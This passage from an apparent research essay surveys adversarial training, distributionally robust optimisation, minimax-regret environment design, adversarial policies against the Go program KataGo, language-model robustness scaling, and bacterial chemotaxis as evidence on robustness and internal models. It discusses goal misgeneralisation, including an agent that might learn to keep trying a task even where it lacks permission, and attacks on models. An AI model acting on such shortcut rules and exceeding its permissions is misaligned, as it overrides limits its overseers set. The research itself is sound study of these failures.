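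These environments also have no transition function in the sense of the goal theorem. The model receives a problem and returns an answer, and its actions along the way change nothing in the environment. The tasks vary in the reasoning they require, which can make a model more capable, but the theorem doesn't cover that kind of variety.

The environments of Wang and colleagues do have a transition function, because each tool reads or changes a database. The 1,000 environments vary substantially, since the model has to handle many different sets of tools and data. But each environment has only ten tasks, far too few for the goal theorem. The tools also come with descriptions of what they do and are designed to give consistent results, so a model can do well by reading the descriptions, without learning any probabilities from experience.

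Some features are the same in all 1,000 environments. The user is always logged in already, and the designers aimed to make every task possible with the tools provided. A model could learn to keep trying until it finds some way to finish. This rule would earn full reward in training, but it would be wrong in an environment where the task is impossible or the model lacks permission to do it. We don't know whether models trained this way learn such a rule, but possible tasks play the same role here as the fixed coin in CoinRun, and 10,000 more of them would not distinguish this rule from one that stops when it should.

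Shah and colleagues observed a small example of this in Gopher, DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter language model. They gave it ten examples of a dialogue in which the computer asks for the values of two unknown variables and then evaluates an expression. When told to evaluate 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, the model output "What's 6?" The numbers and letters varied across the examples, but every expression had two unknowns, so a question was always the right first response.

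In all of these cases, the problem is easy to fix once someone notices which feature never varies. Adding environments at random helps only if the generator varies that feature. Abdel Sadek and colleagues therefore propose letting an adversary search for environments in which the agent's regret is high, so that designers don't have to guess the shortcut in advance.

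## Experiments with adversarial and distributionally robust training

Ordinary training minimises an average loss, but developers can minimise a worst case instead. Adversarial training uses the most damaging small change to each input, distributionally robust optimisation uses the most damaging mixture of the training data, and minimax-regret training uses the environment in which an agent falls furthest short of the best possible performance. All three come closer to the theorems' conditions than ordinary training does. However, they cover only the cases in a set that the designers chose, the search for the worst case is approximate, and success on the worst training cases may not carry over to new ones.

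### Adversarial training

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly, often imperceptibly, so that a model gets it wrong. Random noise rarely has this effect, and a classifier can withstand nearly all random changes but still fail under the worst one. For example, suppose a classifier multiplies the brightness of each of an image's 784 pixels, on a scale from 0 to 1, by a weight of 0.01 or −0.01, adds up the results, and decides by whether the total is above zero. If we raise or lower each pixel by 0.3 at random, the total typically changes by about 0.08. If we instead raise the pixels with positive weights and lower the rest by 0.3, the total rises by 2.35.

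Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, express the goal of adversarial training as a min-max objective:

min over θ of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

Here θ stands for the network's weights, x for an image, y for its correct label and L for the loss. S is the set of allowed changes δ, such as those that alter no pixel by more than ε. Training alternates between two steps:

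1. The inner step searches for the worst change to each image. It starts from a random allowed change, moves every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the loss, cuts back any change larger than ε, and repeats.
2. The outer step adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered images.

The maximum is taken only over changes to each image, and the objective still averages over images. A network could therefore do well on the objective while failing completely on a rare kind of image, as the delivery robot fails at the river errand.

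On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, an ordinary network classified 99.2% of test images correctly, but only 6.4% after a simple one-step attack with ε = 0.3. An adversarially trained network classified 98.8% correctly without an attack and 89.3% under the strongest attack that had access to its weights. On CIFAR-10, a set of colour photographs, an adversarially trained network classified 87.3% correctly without an attack and 45.8% under one.

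On MNIST, accuracy under attack fell sharply once ε went much above the 0.3 used in training. Designers cannot solve this by choosing a huge set of perturbations, because an attacker who can change every pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any image uniformly grey, and then no classifier can succeed.

Robustness also depends on the quality of the inner search. Networks trained against the one-step attack with a large ε resisted that attack but had no resistance to the repeated version. Even the repeated search gives only an upper limit on worst-case accuracy. The MNIST network's accuracy fell from 93.2% against 40 steps from one starting point to 89.3% against 100 steps from each of 20 starting points. Mądry and colleagues restarted the search 100,000 times on a few images and found very similar losses each time, which suggests that much worse changes are hard to find this way, though they acknowledge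 that isolated ones could exist.

Robustness to attacks on the training images may also fail to carry over to new images. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that long adversarial training seriously harmed robustness on test images in four datasets, although long training usually does little harm to ordinary accuracy. Stopping training early matched the gains from nearly all the proposed improvements to adversarial training.

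### The worst group

Distributionally robust optimisation replaces the single training distribution with a set of distributions 𝒬, and minimises the loss under the worst of them:

min over θ of max over Q in 𝒬 of E_Q[ L(θ, x, y) ].

Suppose 90% of a speech recogniser's users speak dialect A and 10% speak dialect B. Further training changes its error rates as follows:

| | Dialect A | Dialect B | Average |
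|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 10% | 20% | 11% |
| After | 6% | 40% | 9.4% |

The second recogniser has a lower average error because A has nine times as many speakers as B, so a gain of 4 points for A outweighs a loss of 20 points for B. Ordinary training therefore selects the second recogniser. If 𝒬 contains every mixture of the two dialects, distributionally robust training selects the first. The error rate for any mixture lies between the rates for the two dialects, so the worst mixture consists entirely of the dialect with the higher error rate. That rate is 20% for the first recogniser and 40% for the second.

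This version, called group DRO, requires someone to name the groups in advance, but another version needs only a minimum group size. Suppose ten equally common users have error rates of 2%, 2%, 2%, 4%, 4%, 6%, 6%, 10%, 24% and 40%, for an average of 10%. The two worst average 32%, so any group that includes at least a fifth of the users has an average error of 32% or less, whether we define the group by dialect, age or type of microphone. In general, the expected loss of the worst subpopulation of size α equals the average of the worst fraction α of the losses, called the conditional value at risk. *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2018) and *Just Train Twice* (2021) both use this equivalence. The same average bounds the expected loss on every new distribution whose density ratio to the training distribution is at most 1/α.

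As α shrinks, this objective approaches the loss on the worst single training case, but it also becomes more sensitive to bad data. *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (2018) points out that noisy or malicious examples also have high losses and can easily resemble a minority group. Training a speech recogniser this way might therefore focus on recordings with the wrong transcript.

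Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, tested group DRO on data with misleading shortcuts. Their Waterbirds dataset shows waterbirds mostly against water and land birds mostly against land. Only 56 of its 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. In CelebA, the task is to recognise blond hair, and few of the blond people are men. In MultiNLI, the task is to decide how two sentences relate, and words such as "never" usually signal a contradiction. These are the accuracies on the worst group in the test data:

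| Dataset | Ordinary training | Group DRO | Ordinary training, strong regularisation | Group DRO, strong regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 60.0% | 76.9% | 21.3% | 84.6% |
| CelebA | 41.1% | 41.1% | 37.8% | 86.7% |
| MultiNLI | 65.7% | 66.4% | 66.0% | 77.7% |

Average accuracy varied by less than 2.5 percentage points within each row, so it gave no warning of these differences.

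Without strong regularisation, the worst-case objective did little on two of the three datasets. The networks were large enough to classify almost every training example correctly, and a network with a perfect training score is optimal under both objectives. Regularisation (a heavy penalty on large weights for the images, and early stopping for the text) kept the networks from fitting every training example, so the choice of objective then determined which group's errors remained.

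Even so, small groups generalised poorly. In the Waterbirds network trained with group DRO and the heavy penalty, accuracy fell by 15.4 points from training to test in the smallest group, which had 56 training examples, and by 1.0 point in the largest. Even for a single fixed model tested on 56 fresh examples, the basic statistical bound leaves a margin of about 16 points. A worst-case objective can make training focus on a rare group, but it cannot add information that the group's examples don't contain.

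### The worst environment

Training a reinforcement learning agent on the environments where it scores lowest is a problem when some environments are impossible. A designer who looks for the maze with the lowest score can wall off the exit, and the agent learns nothing. Choosing the maze with the highest regret, which is the best possible score minus the agent's score, avoids this. The walled-off maze has a regret of 0 because both scores are 0. A long maze where the best possible score is 0.9 and the agent scores 0.2 has a regret of 0.7, so the designer chooses the long maze.

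*Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (2020) introduced PAIRED, a method in which a designer chooses training environments to maximise an agent's regret, the gap between the best possible score and the agent's own. Because the best possible score is usually unknown, a second agent tries the same environments, and PAIRED estimates regret as the difference between the two agents' scores. As the first agent masters simple environments, only harder ones still produce a difference. Agents trained with PAIRED did better in new environments than agents trained with domain randomisation or against a designer that only minimised their score.

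Abdel Sadek and colleagues apply the idea to goal misgeneralisation, as when an agent goes to the end of the level instead of to the coin. Their objective, minimax regret, is to find the policy whose regret is smallest under the worst distribution of levels. They prove that any policy within ε of the best value of this objective is also within ε of optimal under every deployment distribution over the same levels. If the agent can see everything about the level it is in, the best policy has no regret in any level, so a policy within ε of it on this objective has a regret of at most ε in every level. In the earlier example with ε = 0.02, an agent that passed ordinary training could lose more than 0.45 per level in deployment, while one that passed minimax regret training could lose at most 0.02.

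This is a worst-case condition of the kind the theorems use, with regret measured as a difference. If the levels included every mixture of local interventions, such an agent would meet the regret bound of the causal-model theorem. If each level set one of the counting goals from the goal theorem, the agent would also satisfy that theorem's condition, which bounds proportional regret. The best agent has at least a 50% chance of achieving each of those goals, so a difference of 0.05 is a proportional regret of at most 0.1.

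The proof assumes that the set of levels contains the important ones, that the search finds them, and that the reward is correct when it does. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested how well these assumptions hold in practice, using three grid worlds with a mouse in a maze. Cheese usually lies in the top left corner in one world and on a dish in another. The third normally has 3 keys and 10 chests, so collecting every key is sensible. They varied the share of levels that separated the true goal from the misleading one, from one in 100,000 to one in ten, and compared domain randomisation with two regret-based methods. Both regret-based methods store levels with high estimated regret and train on them repeatedly, and one also randomly edits the stored levels.

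Domain randomisation produced goal misgeneralisation until the share of levels that separated the goals reached about 10% in two of the games and 1% in the game with the dish. In the corner game, all the regret-based methods succeeded when that share was 1%. The most flexible of them, which edited levels and used the exact best score, succeeded in all three games at every nonzero share the researchers tried.

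Two weaknesses remained. A search that only draws from the training generator can't find a level that the generator never produces. Editing levels solved this only when the edits could move the cheese away from the corner. Estimates of regret were also unreliable when the researchers did not supply the exact best score. Without it, the search compares the agent's latest score in a level with its highest score there so far. If the agent keeps scoring 1 in a level where 3 is possible, the estimate is zero and the search discards a level that it should keep. With this estimate, the editing method did worse than domain randomisation in the game with keys and chests.

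### Superhuman Go programs

Programs that learn the board game Go by playing against themselves train against an adversary. In idealised forms of self-play, the players converge on strategies that no opponent can exploit. In practice, the opponent is a copy of the same program and has the same blind spots.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an adversary against a frozen copy of KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, using about 14% of the computing used to train KataGo. When KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, enough to be superhuman, the adversary won 97% of games. It still won 72% when KataGo examined ten million positions per move, which takes over an hour per move on good consumer hardware.

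The adversary lost to human amateurs, but it beat KataGo by luring it into forming a large ring of stones and then capturing the ring. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. A human Go expert learned the trick from the game records and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. KataGo therefore plays at a superhuman level on average but has nearly maximal regret against one simple strategy, so a theorem that requires success against every opponent doesn't apply to it.

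KataGo's developer responded by starting 0.08% of its training games from positions with such rings. The original adversary then won none of 50 games against a later network that examined only 32 positions per move. But after further training, the adversary won 47% of games against the same network, even when the network examined 4,096 positions per move.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence and two others. One alternated between training an adversary and training KataGo to beat it, for nine rounds. The other replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which processes the board through small local regions, with a transformer. They then trained new adversaries against each defended program:

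| Defence | Positions the defender examined per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ring positions in training, December 2023 network | 512 | 91% |
| Ring positions in training, May 2024 network | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of adversarial training | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of adversarial training | 65,536 | 42% |
| Transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The rows use different adversaries, so they can't be used to rank the defences. The first adversary found a new exploit in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones, then can't recover because of a rule against repeating positions. The others captured rings again, with variations that human players find trivial. The adversary that won 81% of games was trained with less than 5% of the computing used for the defended program, but it won only 4% once the program examined 4,096 positions.

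Defending against any known adversary took little computing. By the end of the nine rounds, the program beat every earlier adversary in nearly all games, but it had not learned a general rule for judging whether a ring is safe. Nine adversaries may be too few. In the experiments on in-context learning, transformers kept memorising until they had trained on thousands of tasks. Tseng and colleagues suggest that a much larger collection of attacks might work, but finding attacks used 18 times as much computing as defending against them. They also suspect that self-play contributes to the weakness, since it appears in programs with different network designs. The newest network they tested dates from May 2024, so later ones may be harder to beat.

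The same pattern has appeared outside Go. *Probing and Enhancing the Robustness of GNN-based QEC Decoders with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) attacked a network that corrects errors in quantum computers. Adversarial training cut the attack's success rate from 91.2% to 16.2%, but a retrained attacker found a new weak point. In *When Actions Disappear* (2026), an adversary removed some of the legal moves available to self-play agents in poker and other games, and the agents did not recover with more training. Targeted removals did 2.2 times as much damage as random ones in a poker game with 50 states, and 4.8 times as much in a game from the same family with 5,531 states.

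### Does robustness improve with scale?

Larger networks have more capacity to fit worst cases. Mądry and colleagues found that small networks trained against a strong attack assigned every image to the same class, although they could learn to classify unperturbed images. It is less clear whether larger networks are more robust without adversarial training.

In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) attacked language models with between 7.6 million and 14 billion parameters, mostly on classification tasks such as spotting spam. Larger models were often harder to fool, but on the spam task one model was easier to fool than another with a fiftieth of its parameters. Adversarial training helped at every size, and on several tasks five rounds cut the attacks' success rate from above 90% to below 20%. Larger models needed fewer examples but more computing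 to reach a given robustness. They also kept more of their robustness when the attack changed moderately, but no model reliably resisted a very different kind of attack. When attacker and defender both doubled their computing, the attacker benefited more. That advantage shrank as models grew, so defenders might eventually have the advantage if the trend continues.

Studies from 2025 and 2026 mostly found that training matters more than size for robustness. *On the Scaling of Robustness and Effectiveness in Dense Retrieval* (2025) found that the robustness of search models followed a smooth scaling law only after adversarial training. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) compared models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters that score the quality of text, and the 3-billion model was generally the most robust. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) found that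 extra computing while a model is in use can make it substantially more robust, but only if training has prepared the model to use it that way. In the most favourable recent result, *GPT-Red* (2026), language models became steadily more robust on held-out tests as they trained against an attacker that was also learning.

*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) reports a stronger effect of size in image models, with failure rates falling by about 13 percentage points for each tenfold increase in parameters. But that figure is an average over random changes, masks and common image corruptions. These tests are fixed and involve no search for the worst change to each image, so the result mostly shows that larger models do better on average over a wider distribution. *Bigger Is Safer* (2026) proves that capacity reduces adversarial risk in a simplified linear model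 of in-context learning, and describes its test on language data as a stress test rather than a validation.

The theorems assume robustness to cases that training did not cover, and scaling has helped least with those cases. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) concludes from earlier work that the gains from adversarial training remain largely specific to the type of attack used in training, even as models grow.

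### Changes inside robustly trained networks

If robust training forced networks to acquire the structure that the theorems predict, robustly trained networks should differ internally from ordinary ones, and in some ways they do. *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations* (2019) found that an image can be roughly reconstructed from an adversarially trained network's representation of it, and that images with similar representations also look similar to people. In ordinary networks, two images can have almost the same representation and look nothing alike. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) found that adversarial training reduced superposition, the packing of more features into a network than it has dimensions, in small artificial networks. *Rethinking Robust Contrastive Learning from the Adversarial Perspective* (2023) found that adversarial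 training made differently trained networks more alike, and cites a 2022 result that robust networks converge whatever their architecture.

This convergence resembles Nayebi's result that two minimal agents with almost no regret on the same tests must have equivalent memories. But adversarially trained networks are far from zero regret and are not guaranteed to be minimal. More fundamentally, adversarial training on images rewards a network for ignoring small changes, because they leave the correct label the same. The necessity theorems instead rely on cases that look similar but call for different actions, which an agent must learn to tell apart. This training can therefore change a network a great deal without requiring it to model what causes what.

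Go comes closer, because one stone can decide whether a ring is safe. Wang and colleagues compared KataGo's activations on two positions that differed by a single stone, which broke the ring in one of them. The activations differed strongly in a few channels of one layer. Adversarial training had changed the network's response to the ring in much the same channels, so it seems to have adjusted how the network handles rings. The adjustment fell short of a correct general rule, since new adversaries still beat the defended programs.

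Minimax-regret training should be the best candidate for producing the predicted structure, because its worst cases include levels in which the right action changes. The grid-world experiments measured the agents' scores but did not examine their networks. Researchers could train agents on the same set of levels with and without the regret-based search, then use a method such as P-learning to extract a model of the environment from each group and compare it with the true environment.

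## Evidence from cells and networks whose own parameters vary

Adversarial and regret-based training vary the conditions a system faces, but not the system itself. Living cells must also cope with changes in themselves. A cell inherits a random share of its parent's proteins, its reaction rates shift with temperature, and mutations alter its enzymes. Biology is therefore the natural place to look for systems that keep working while their own parameters vary. The best-studied example is how bacteria find food.

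### Bacterial chemotaxis

Chemotaxis is movement towards or away from a chemical. The bacterium *Escherichia coli* swims in straight runs of about a second, separated by tumbles of about a tenth of a second that point it in a new random direction. It is too small to compare concentrations at its two ends, so it compares them over time. When the concentration of an attractant (a chemical it swims towards) is rising, it tumbles less often, so its runs last longer.

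This works only if the tumbling rate returns to normal once the concentration stops changing. Otherwise a bacterium in a rich environment would hardly ever tumble and could not react to further increases. According to the Biocircuits textbook chapter *Exact adaptation in the chemotaxis pathway*, the resting tumbling rate stays the same over more than five orders of magnitude of attractant concentration. Biologists call this exact or perfect adaptation.

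Receptors on the cell surface switch between an active and an inactive state, and active receptors trigger tumbling. An attractant makes receptors less likely to be active. The cell compensates over several minutes by attaching small chemical tags called methyl groups, which make the receptors more likely to be active. The enzyme CheR adds the tags and CheB removes them. For adaptation to be exact, the change in the number of tags must cancel the attractant's effect at every concentration.

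### The model of Barkai and Leibler

Earlier models achieved this by choosing the reaction rates precisely, so a small change in any enzyme would have ruined the result. Barkai and Leibler (1997), in *Robustness in simple biochemical networks*, proposed a mechanism that needs no such tuning. It assumes that CheR always works at full speed and that CheB removes tags only from active receptors. In its simplest form, the number of tagged receptors M then changes at the rate

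dM/dt = V_R − V_B × A/(K + A),

where A is the number of active receptors, V_R and V_B are the top speeds of CheR and CheB, and K is the activity at which CheB works at half speed. M stops changing only when

A = K × V_R/(V_B − V_R).

The attractant concentration does not appear in this formula, so activity returns to the same level whatever the concentration. Suppose CheB's top speed is ten times CheR's, as in Barkai and Leibler's reference model, where each cell has 200 molecules of CheR and 2,000 of CheB. Activity then rests at K/9. A cell with twice as much CheR rests at K/4, but it still returns to K/4 after every change in the attractant. With ten times as much CheR, there is no resting level, because CheB cannot remove tags as fast as CheR adds them, and the tags accumulate until the receptors have no free sites.

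Barkai and Leibler tested a fuller version of the model, with nine reaction rates and three enzyme and receptor concentrations, by simulating thousands of randomly altered cells. When they changed every parameter by a factor of two, more than 80% of the altered cells still came within 15% of perfect adaptation. They could change most of the reaction rates individually by several orders of magnitude without much effect. But the time a cell took to adapt varied a great deal.

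These simulations keep the wiring fixed. CheB must act only on active receptors, and CheR must not depend on how many tags are already in place. If CheB also removed tags from inactive receptors, the attractant would affect the resting level again. The network therefore tolerates changes in reaction rates, but not arbitrary changes in which reactions occur.

### Experiments on living bacteria

In 1999, Alon, Surette and colleagues tested the model by changing the concentrations of the chemotaxis proteins in living cells. To vary CheR, they engineered bacteria whose production of the enzyme they could control, then added a saturating dose of attractant and filmed the cells. According to Deviprasad Rao's student term paper, *Robustness in biological systems* (2011), CheR ranged from 0.5 to 50 times its natural level.

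In the measurements that Biocircuits reproduces, CheR ranged from about 0.4 to 5.7 times its natural level. Over that range, the adaptation time fell from 22 minutes to 1 minute and the resting tumbling rate rose from 0.19 to 0.65 tumbles per second. The precision of adaptation, which is 1 when the tumbling rate returns exactly to its starting value, stayed between about 0.8 and 1.2. Cells with no CheR did not tumble. The model predicts that precision will stay stable while the other two properties vary, so these measurements are much stronger evidence for it than stable adaptation alone would have been. Deviprasad Rao reports that cells still adapted exactly at 50 times the natural level. If so, they tolerated far more than the tenfold increase that breaks the simple equation, which would suggest that the reference model's numbers do not quite match those in the cell.

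The variation also occurs naturally. Keegstra, Kamino and colleagues (2017) measured signalling in single *E. coli* cells and found pervasive variability, both between genetically identical cells and within one cell over time. Barkai and Leibler had noted that adaptation time and tumbling rate vary together among identical cells, and showed that random differences in CheR would explain this.

But adaptation isn't always exact. In *Precision and kinetics of adaptation in bacterial chemotaxis*, Meir, Jakovljevic and colleagues found that cells with a single type of receptor adapted measurably less precisely once the attractant reached 10 micromolar. Exact adaptation may also matter less to the bacterium than it does to theorists. Adaptation is robust to the ratio of CheR to CheB, but success at finding food depends on it. Researchers who measured both enzymes in swimming bacteria found that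 cells accumulated near an attractant best at the natural ratio.

### Does exact adaptation require integral feedback?

Yi, Huang and colleagues (2000), in *Robust perfect adaptation in bacterial chemotaxis through integral feedback control*, recognised the model as an integrator, the device that held the room at exactly 20°C even as the heater aged. The number of tags keeps changing until activity returns to its resting level. They argue that adaptation can be both perfect and robust only with some form of integral control, as the internal model principle suggests.

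For a linear system, a short calculation shows why. Write the system's internal state as x, the constant input as u, and the output, measured from its resting level, as y:

x′ = Ax + bu,  y = cx + du.

If the system is stable, x settles at −A⁻¹bu, so y returns to zero only if d = cA⁻¹b. In that case, z = cA⁻¹x changes at the rate cx + cA⁻¹bu = cx + du = y, so z is an integrator that accumulates the output's deviations.

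The calculation does not assume robustness, so any stable linear system that adapts perfectly contains such a z, even if it adapts only through a lucky choice of constants. Suppose an input directly raises the output by p units and also slowly builds up an antagonist that lowers it by q units. If p equals q, the output returns to its resting level, and the amount of antagonist is proportional to the integral of the output. If q drifts down by 10%, a tenth of the initial response becomes permanent and the integrator disappears. According to Xiao and Doyle, a system adapts perfectly if and only if it has an integral control variable, and it does so robustly if that variable is a structural property of the system that does not depend on uncertain parameters.

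The integrator also doesn't have to involve feedback from the output. *Transient dynamic phenotypes as criteria for model discrimination* gives the incoherent feed-forward loop, in which an input affects the output by two opposing routes, as another way to adapt. The antagonist with p and q is one example, but a better version divides the signal instead of subtracting from it. Suppose that, for input u, the antagonist settles at 2u and the output is 10u divided by the amount of antagonist. The output then settles at 5 for every input. If the 2 becomes 2.2, the output settles at about 4.5 for every input, so adaptation survives the change without feedback.

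The two mechanisms respond differently to a disturbance in the output itself. If the 10 in the feed-forward loop drops to 9, the resting output falls by a tenth and nothing corrects it, because the antagonist responds only to the input. In Barkai and Leibler's model, the tags respond to activity, so the cell adapts to anything that changes activity, including influences unrelated to the attractant.

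*E. coli* in any case has a very limited model of its surroundings. The tags amount to a memory of one quantity, and they reproduce only the behaviour of a constant concentration. When a bacterium swims steadily up a gradient, the concentration keeps rising, and a single integrator leaves a permanent error. That error keeps activity low and the bacterium swimming in the right direction. A second integrator would model a rising concentration better, but it would cancel the error that the bacterium needs.

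### Theorems about reaction networks

Control theory lets a designer use negative numbers and exact sums, but a cell has only molecules, whose counts cannot fall below zero. In *Universal structural requirements for maximal robust perfect adaptation in biomolecular networks*, Gupta and Khammash (2022) proved what structure a network of chemical reactions must have for its output to adapt under changes to virtually all of its parameters. They call this property maximal robust perfect adaptation and derive from it an internal model principle for biochemistry.

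The condition concerns how many molecules of each kind each reaction makes or uses up. Roughly, there must be a weighted count of molecules that only two reactions change, and the ratio of their rates must depend only on the output. At steady state, the two reactions' effects on the count cancel, which fixes the ratio and therefore the output. In the simplified chemotaxis model, the count is the number of tagged receptors, and the two reactions are tagging and untagging.

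Another design uses two molecules that destroy each other. Suppose a cell makes molecule Z₁ at a constant 10 per minute and Z₂ at 2 per minute for every molecule of the output X, while Z₁ stimulates production of X. When a Z₁ meets a Z₂, both disappear, which leaves the difference Z₁ − Z₂ unchanged. The difference therefore changes at a rate of 10 − 2X per minute, so it is constant only when X = 5. Changing how strongly Z₁ stimulates X, how quickly X breaks down, or how fast Z₁ and Z₂ destroy each other does not affect this value, provided the network still settles.

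Cell growth undermines the design, because the integrator leaks as the expanding cell dilutes every molecule. If growth removes 2% of the control molecules per minute and the difference needed to sustain X is 40, then 10 − 2X − 0.8 = 0 and X rests at 4.6 instead of 5. Real cells therefore probably meet the theorem's condition, exact adaptation whatever the parameters, only approximately. *Evolutionary Stability of Small Molecular Regulatory Networks That Exhibit Near-Perfect Adaptation* (2023) suggests that perfect adaptation may be extremely rare and that near-perfect adaptation may be good enough for a living cell.

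This weakens the case for treating chemotaxis as a confirmation of the theorems. The bacterium has roughly the structure they predict, but biologists know this from studying its enzymes. Approximate adaptation alone would not have proved it, because an equally precise cell could, in principle, use a strong proportional response instead.

### Mutational robustness

Mutations change a cell's parameters permanently. A genotype is mutationally robust if most mutations don't impair its function. Barkai and Leibler expected robust networks to have an evolutionary advantage because they could tolerate genetic differences and would have more room to evolve.

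Natural selection can favour mutational robustness even when the more robust genotype performs worse. Suppose one genotype makes 1.5 copies of itself in the time that another makes 1, but 90% of mutations are fatal to the fast genotype and only 30% to the slow one. If each copy carries U mutations on average, the numbers of surviving copies are 1.5e^(−0.9U) and e^(−0.3U). The fast genotype leaves more surviving copies when U = 0.1 (1.37 against 0.97) but fewer when U = 1 (0.61 against 0.74).

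Wilke, Wang and colleagues (2001) observed this reversal in *Evolution of digital organisms at high mutation rates leads to survival of the flattest*. Digital organisms are short computer programs that copy themselves, with occasional random errors, and compete for processing time. The researchers evolved 40 pairs of populations, each pair from a common ancestor, with one population at four times the mutation rate of the other. In 12 pairs, the dominant program from the low-mutation population copied itself more than 1.5 times as fast as its counterpart. When the two programs in each of these pairs competed at a range of mutation rates, the slower one won in all 12 cases once the rate was high enough. "Flattest" refers to a graph of fitness against genotype, on which the slower programs occupied lower but broader hills.

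This is good evidence that selection under varying parameters produces tolerance to that variation, but not that it produces a model of the environment, because the environment was the same for both populations in every pair. The selection is also average-case, since a lineage succeeds if enough of its offspring survive, even if others fail completely.

### How training perturbs a network's weights

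A neural network's weights correspond to a cell's reaction rates, and several training methods disturb the weights or the signals that pass through them.

Dropout switches off random units in the network at each training step, so no unit can depend on any particular other unit. At a rate of 10%, it switches off each unit one time in ten and scales up the unit's output by 11% the rest of the time. Developers turn dropout off when they use the network.

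Weight noise adds a small random number to every weight before each step. If the noise has standard deviation σ, the average loss under noise is approximately

L(w) + (σ²/2) × (the sum of the loss's curvatures along each weight),

so training favours weights around which the loss is flat. Gradient noise is an unavoidable by-product of training on small random batches, since each batch pulls the weights in a slightly different direction. It shakes the weights along the way but does not add a term to the objective.

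Sharpness-aware minimisation replaces random noise with a search for the worst change. Foret, Kleiner and colleagues (2020), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization*, minimise

max over ε with ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ of L(w + ε).

Training approximates the maximum loss by taking one step of length ρ in the direction that raises the loss fastest, then updates the original weights using the gradient at that point. This is analogous to adversarial training, but it perturbs the weights instead of the inputs.

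These perturbations are mostly small compared with the ones in cells:

| Source of variation | What changes | Typical size |
|---|---|---|
| Dropout at 10% | each unit's output | silent one time in ten |
| Sharpness-aware minimisation, ρ = 0.05 | all weights together | 0.1% of their overall length, for a million weights of typical size 0.05 |
| Rounding weights to 8 bits | each weight | at most 0.4% of the largest weight |
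| Barkai and Leibler's simulations | every reaction rate and concentration | a factor of two |

The comparison is rough, because a 0.1% change in the worst direction can do more damage than a much larger random change. But training with any of these methods exposes a network to only a narrow range of changes to its parameters, and all of the methods except sharpness-aware minimisation optimise average performance over those changes rather than performance under the worst one.

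### Tolerance to weight changes and tolerance to new environments

Suppose a tiny network multiplies its input by a and then by b, and its task is to return the input unchanged. Any pair with ab = 1 does this perfectly, including a = b = 1 and a = 10, b = 0.1. If we add random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to both weights, the average squared error for an input of 1 is 0.02 for the first pair and 1.0 for the second, so the first network is about fifty times more tolerant of changes to its weights. Without noise, the two networks compute the same function, so they give identical answers in every environment, including unfamiliar ones.

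A network can therefore tolerate changes to its weights without tolerating changes to its environment, and vice versa, because the first depends on how it implements its function and the second on which function it implements. If an agent in CoinRun contained a hundred redundant copies of the rule "go to the end of the level", it would behave the same after losing half of them, but it would still miss the coin if someone moved the coin. Weight noise might even favour that agent over one that looks for the coin, if the simpler rule is easier to implement robustly.

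Weight perturbation can still influence which function a network learns when several fit the training data, because some functions have flatter implementations than others. In a related case, Raventós and colleagues found that a penalty on large weights lowered the number of tasks needed for a general solution. But a penalty isn't noise, and it worked only alongside thousands of different tasks, which made a general solution better than a memorised one.

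### Could varying weights produce an internal model?

Noise in the weights can work against the structure that the internal model principle predicts. Suppose a recurrent network controls the aged heater, which gives 1.8°C per kilowatt, when it is 10°C outside. At each step the network multiplies its previous power setting by a learned weight a and adds 0.1 kW for each degree of error. With a = 1 the network is an integrator, and the room settles at exactly 20°C. With a = 0.99 the room settles at 19.5°C, and with a = 1.01 at 20.6°C. Training cannot keep the error at zero if a is noisy. Responding five times as strongly to the error reduces the shortfall at a = 0.99 to about 0.1°C, so training under weight noise would favor a stronger response to errors over a more exact memory of the previous setting.

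Bacteria largely avoid this problem because they don't have to tune anything to keep their memory. A methyl group stays on a receptor until an enzyme removes it, which is equivalent to a = 1. Similarly, a memory cell in the original long short-term memory network carried its value forward with a weight fixed at exactly 1, which noise in the learned weights cannot alter. If a network could store memory with either a learned or a fixed weight, training under weight noise would probably favor the fixed one, though this is a prediction from the arithmetic and not an experimental result.

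The standard evaluations of weight perturbation cannot test whether it produces an internal model. Foret and colleagues judged their method mainly by accuracy on image classification, where there is no disturbance to cancel and so no use for an integrator. The robot hand that OpenAI trained on randomised physics is closer, since its controller showed signs of adapting to different hands, but there the body varied while the weights stayed fixed. A direct test would train recurrent controllers against constant disturbances of unknown size, with and without noise in the weights and with and without variation in the equipment being controlled. Researchers could then look inside each controller for a quantity that stays constant when the error is zero and changes whenever it is not. If that quantity appeared only when the equipment varied, weight noise would have made the controllers more tolerant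 without giving them an internal model.

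## What deployed language models show about uniform competence

In the experiments so far, researchers controlled their systems' training. Only developers control the training of commercial language models, so everyone else has to judge these models by their performance. We can still ask whether any of them comes near a uniform regret bound, a single limit on regret that holds for every task in a broad class.

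### Time horizons at two reliability levels

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, tests them on about 230 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It measures a task's difficulty by how long skilled people take to complete it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the task length at which it is expected to succeed half the time, and its 80% time horizon as the length at which it is expected to succeed four times in five. Neither figure measures how long a model can work unattended.

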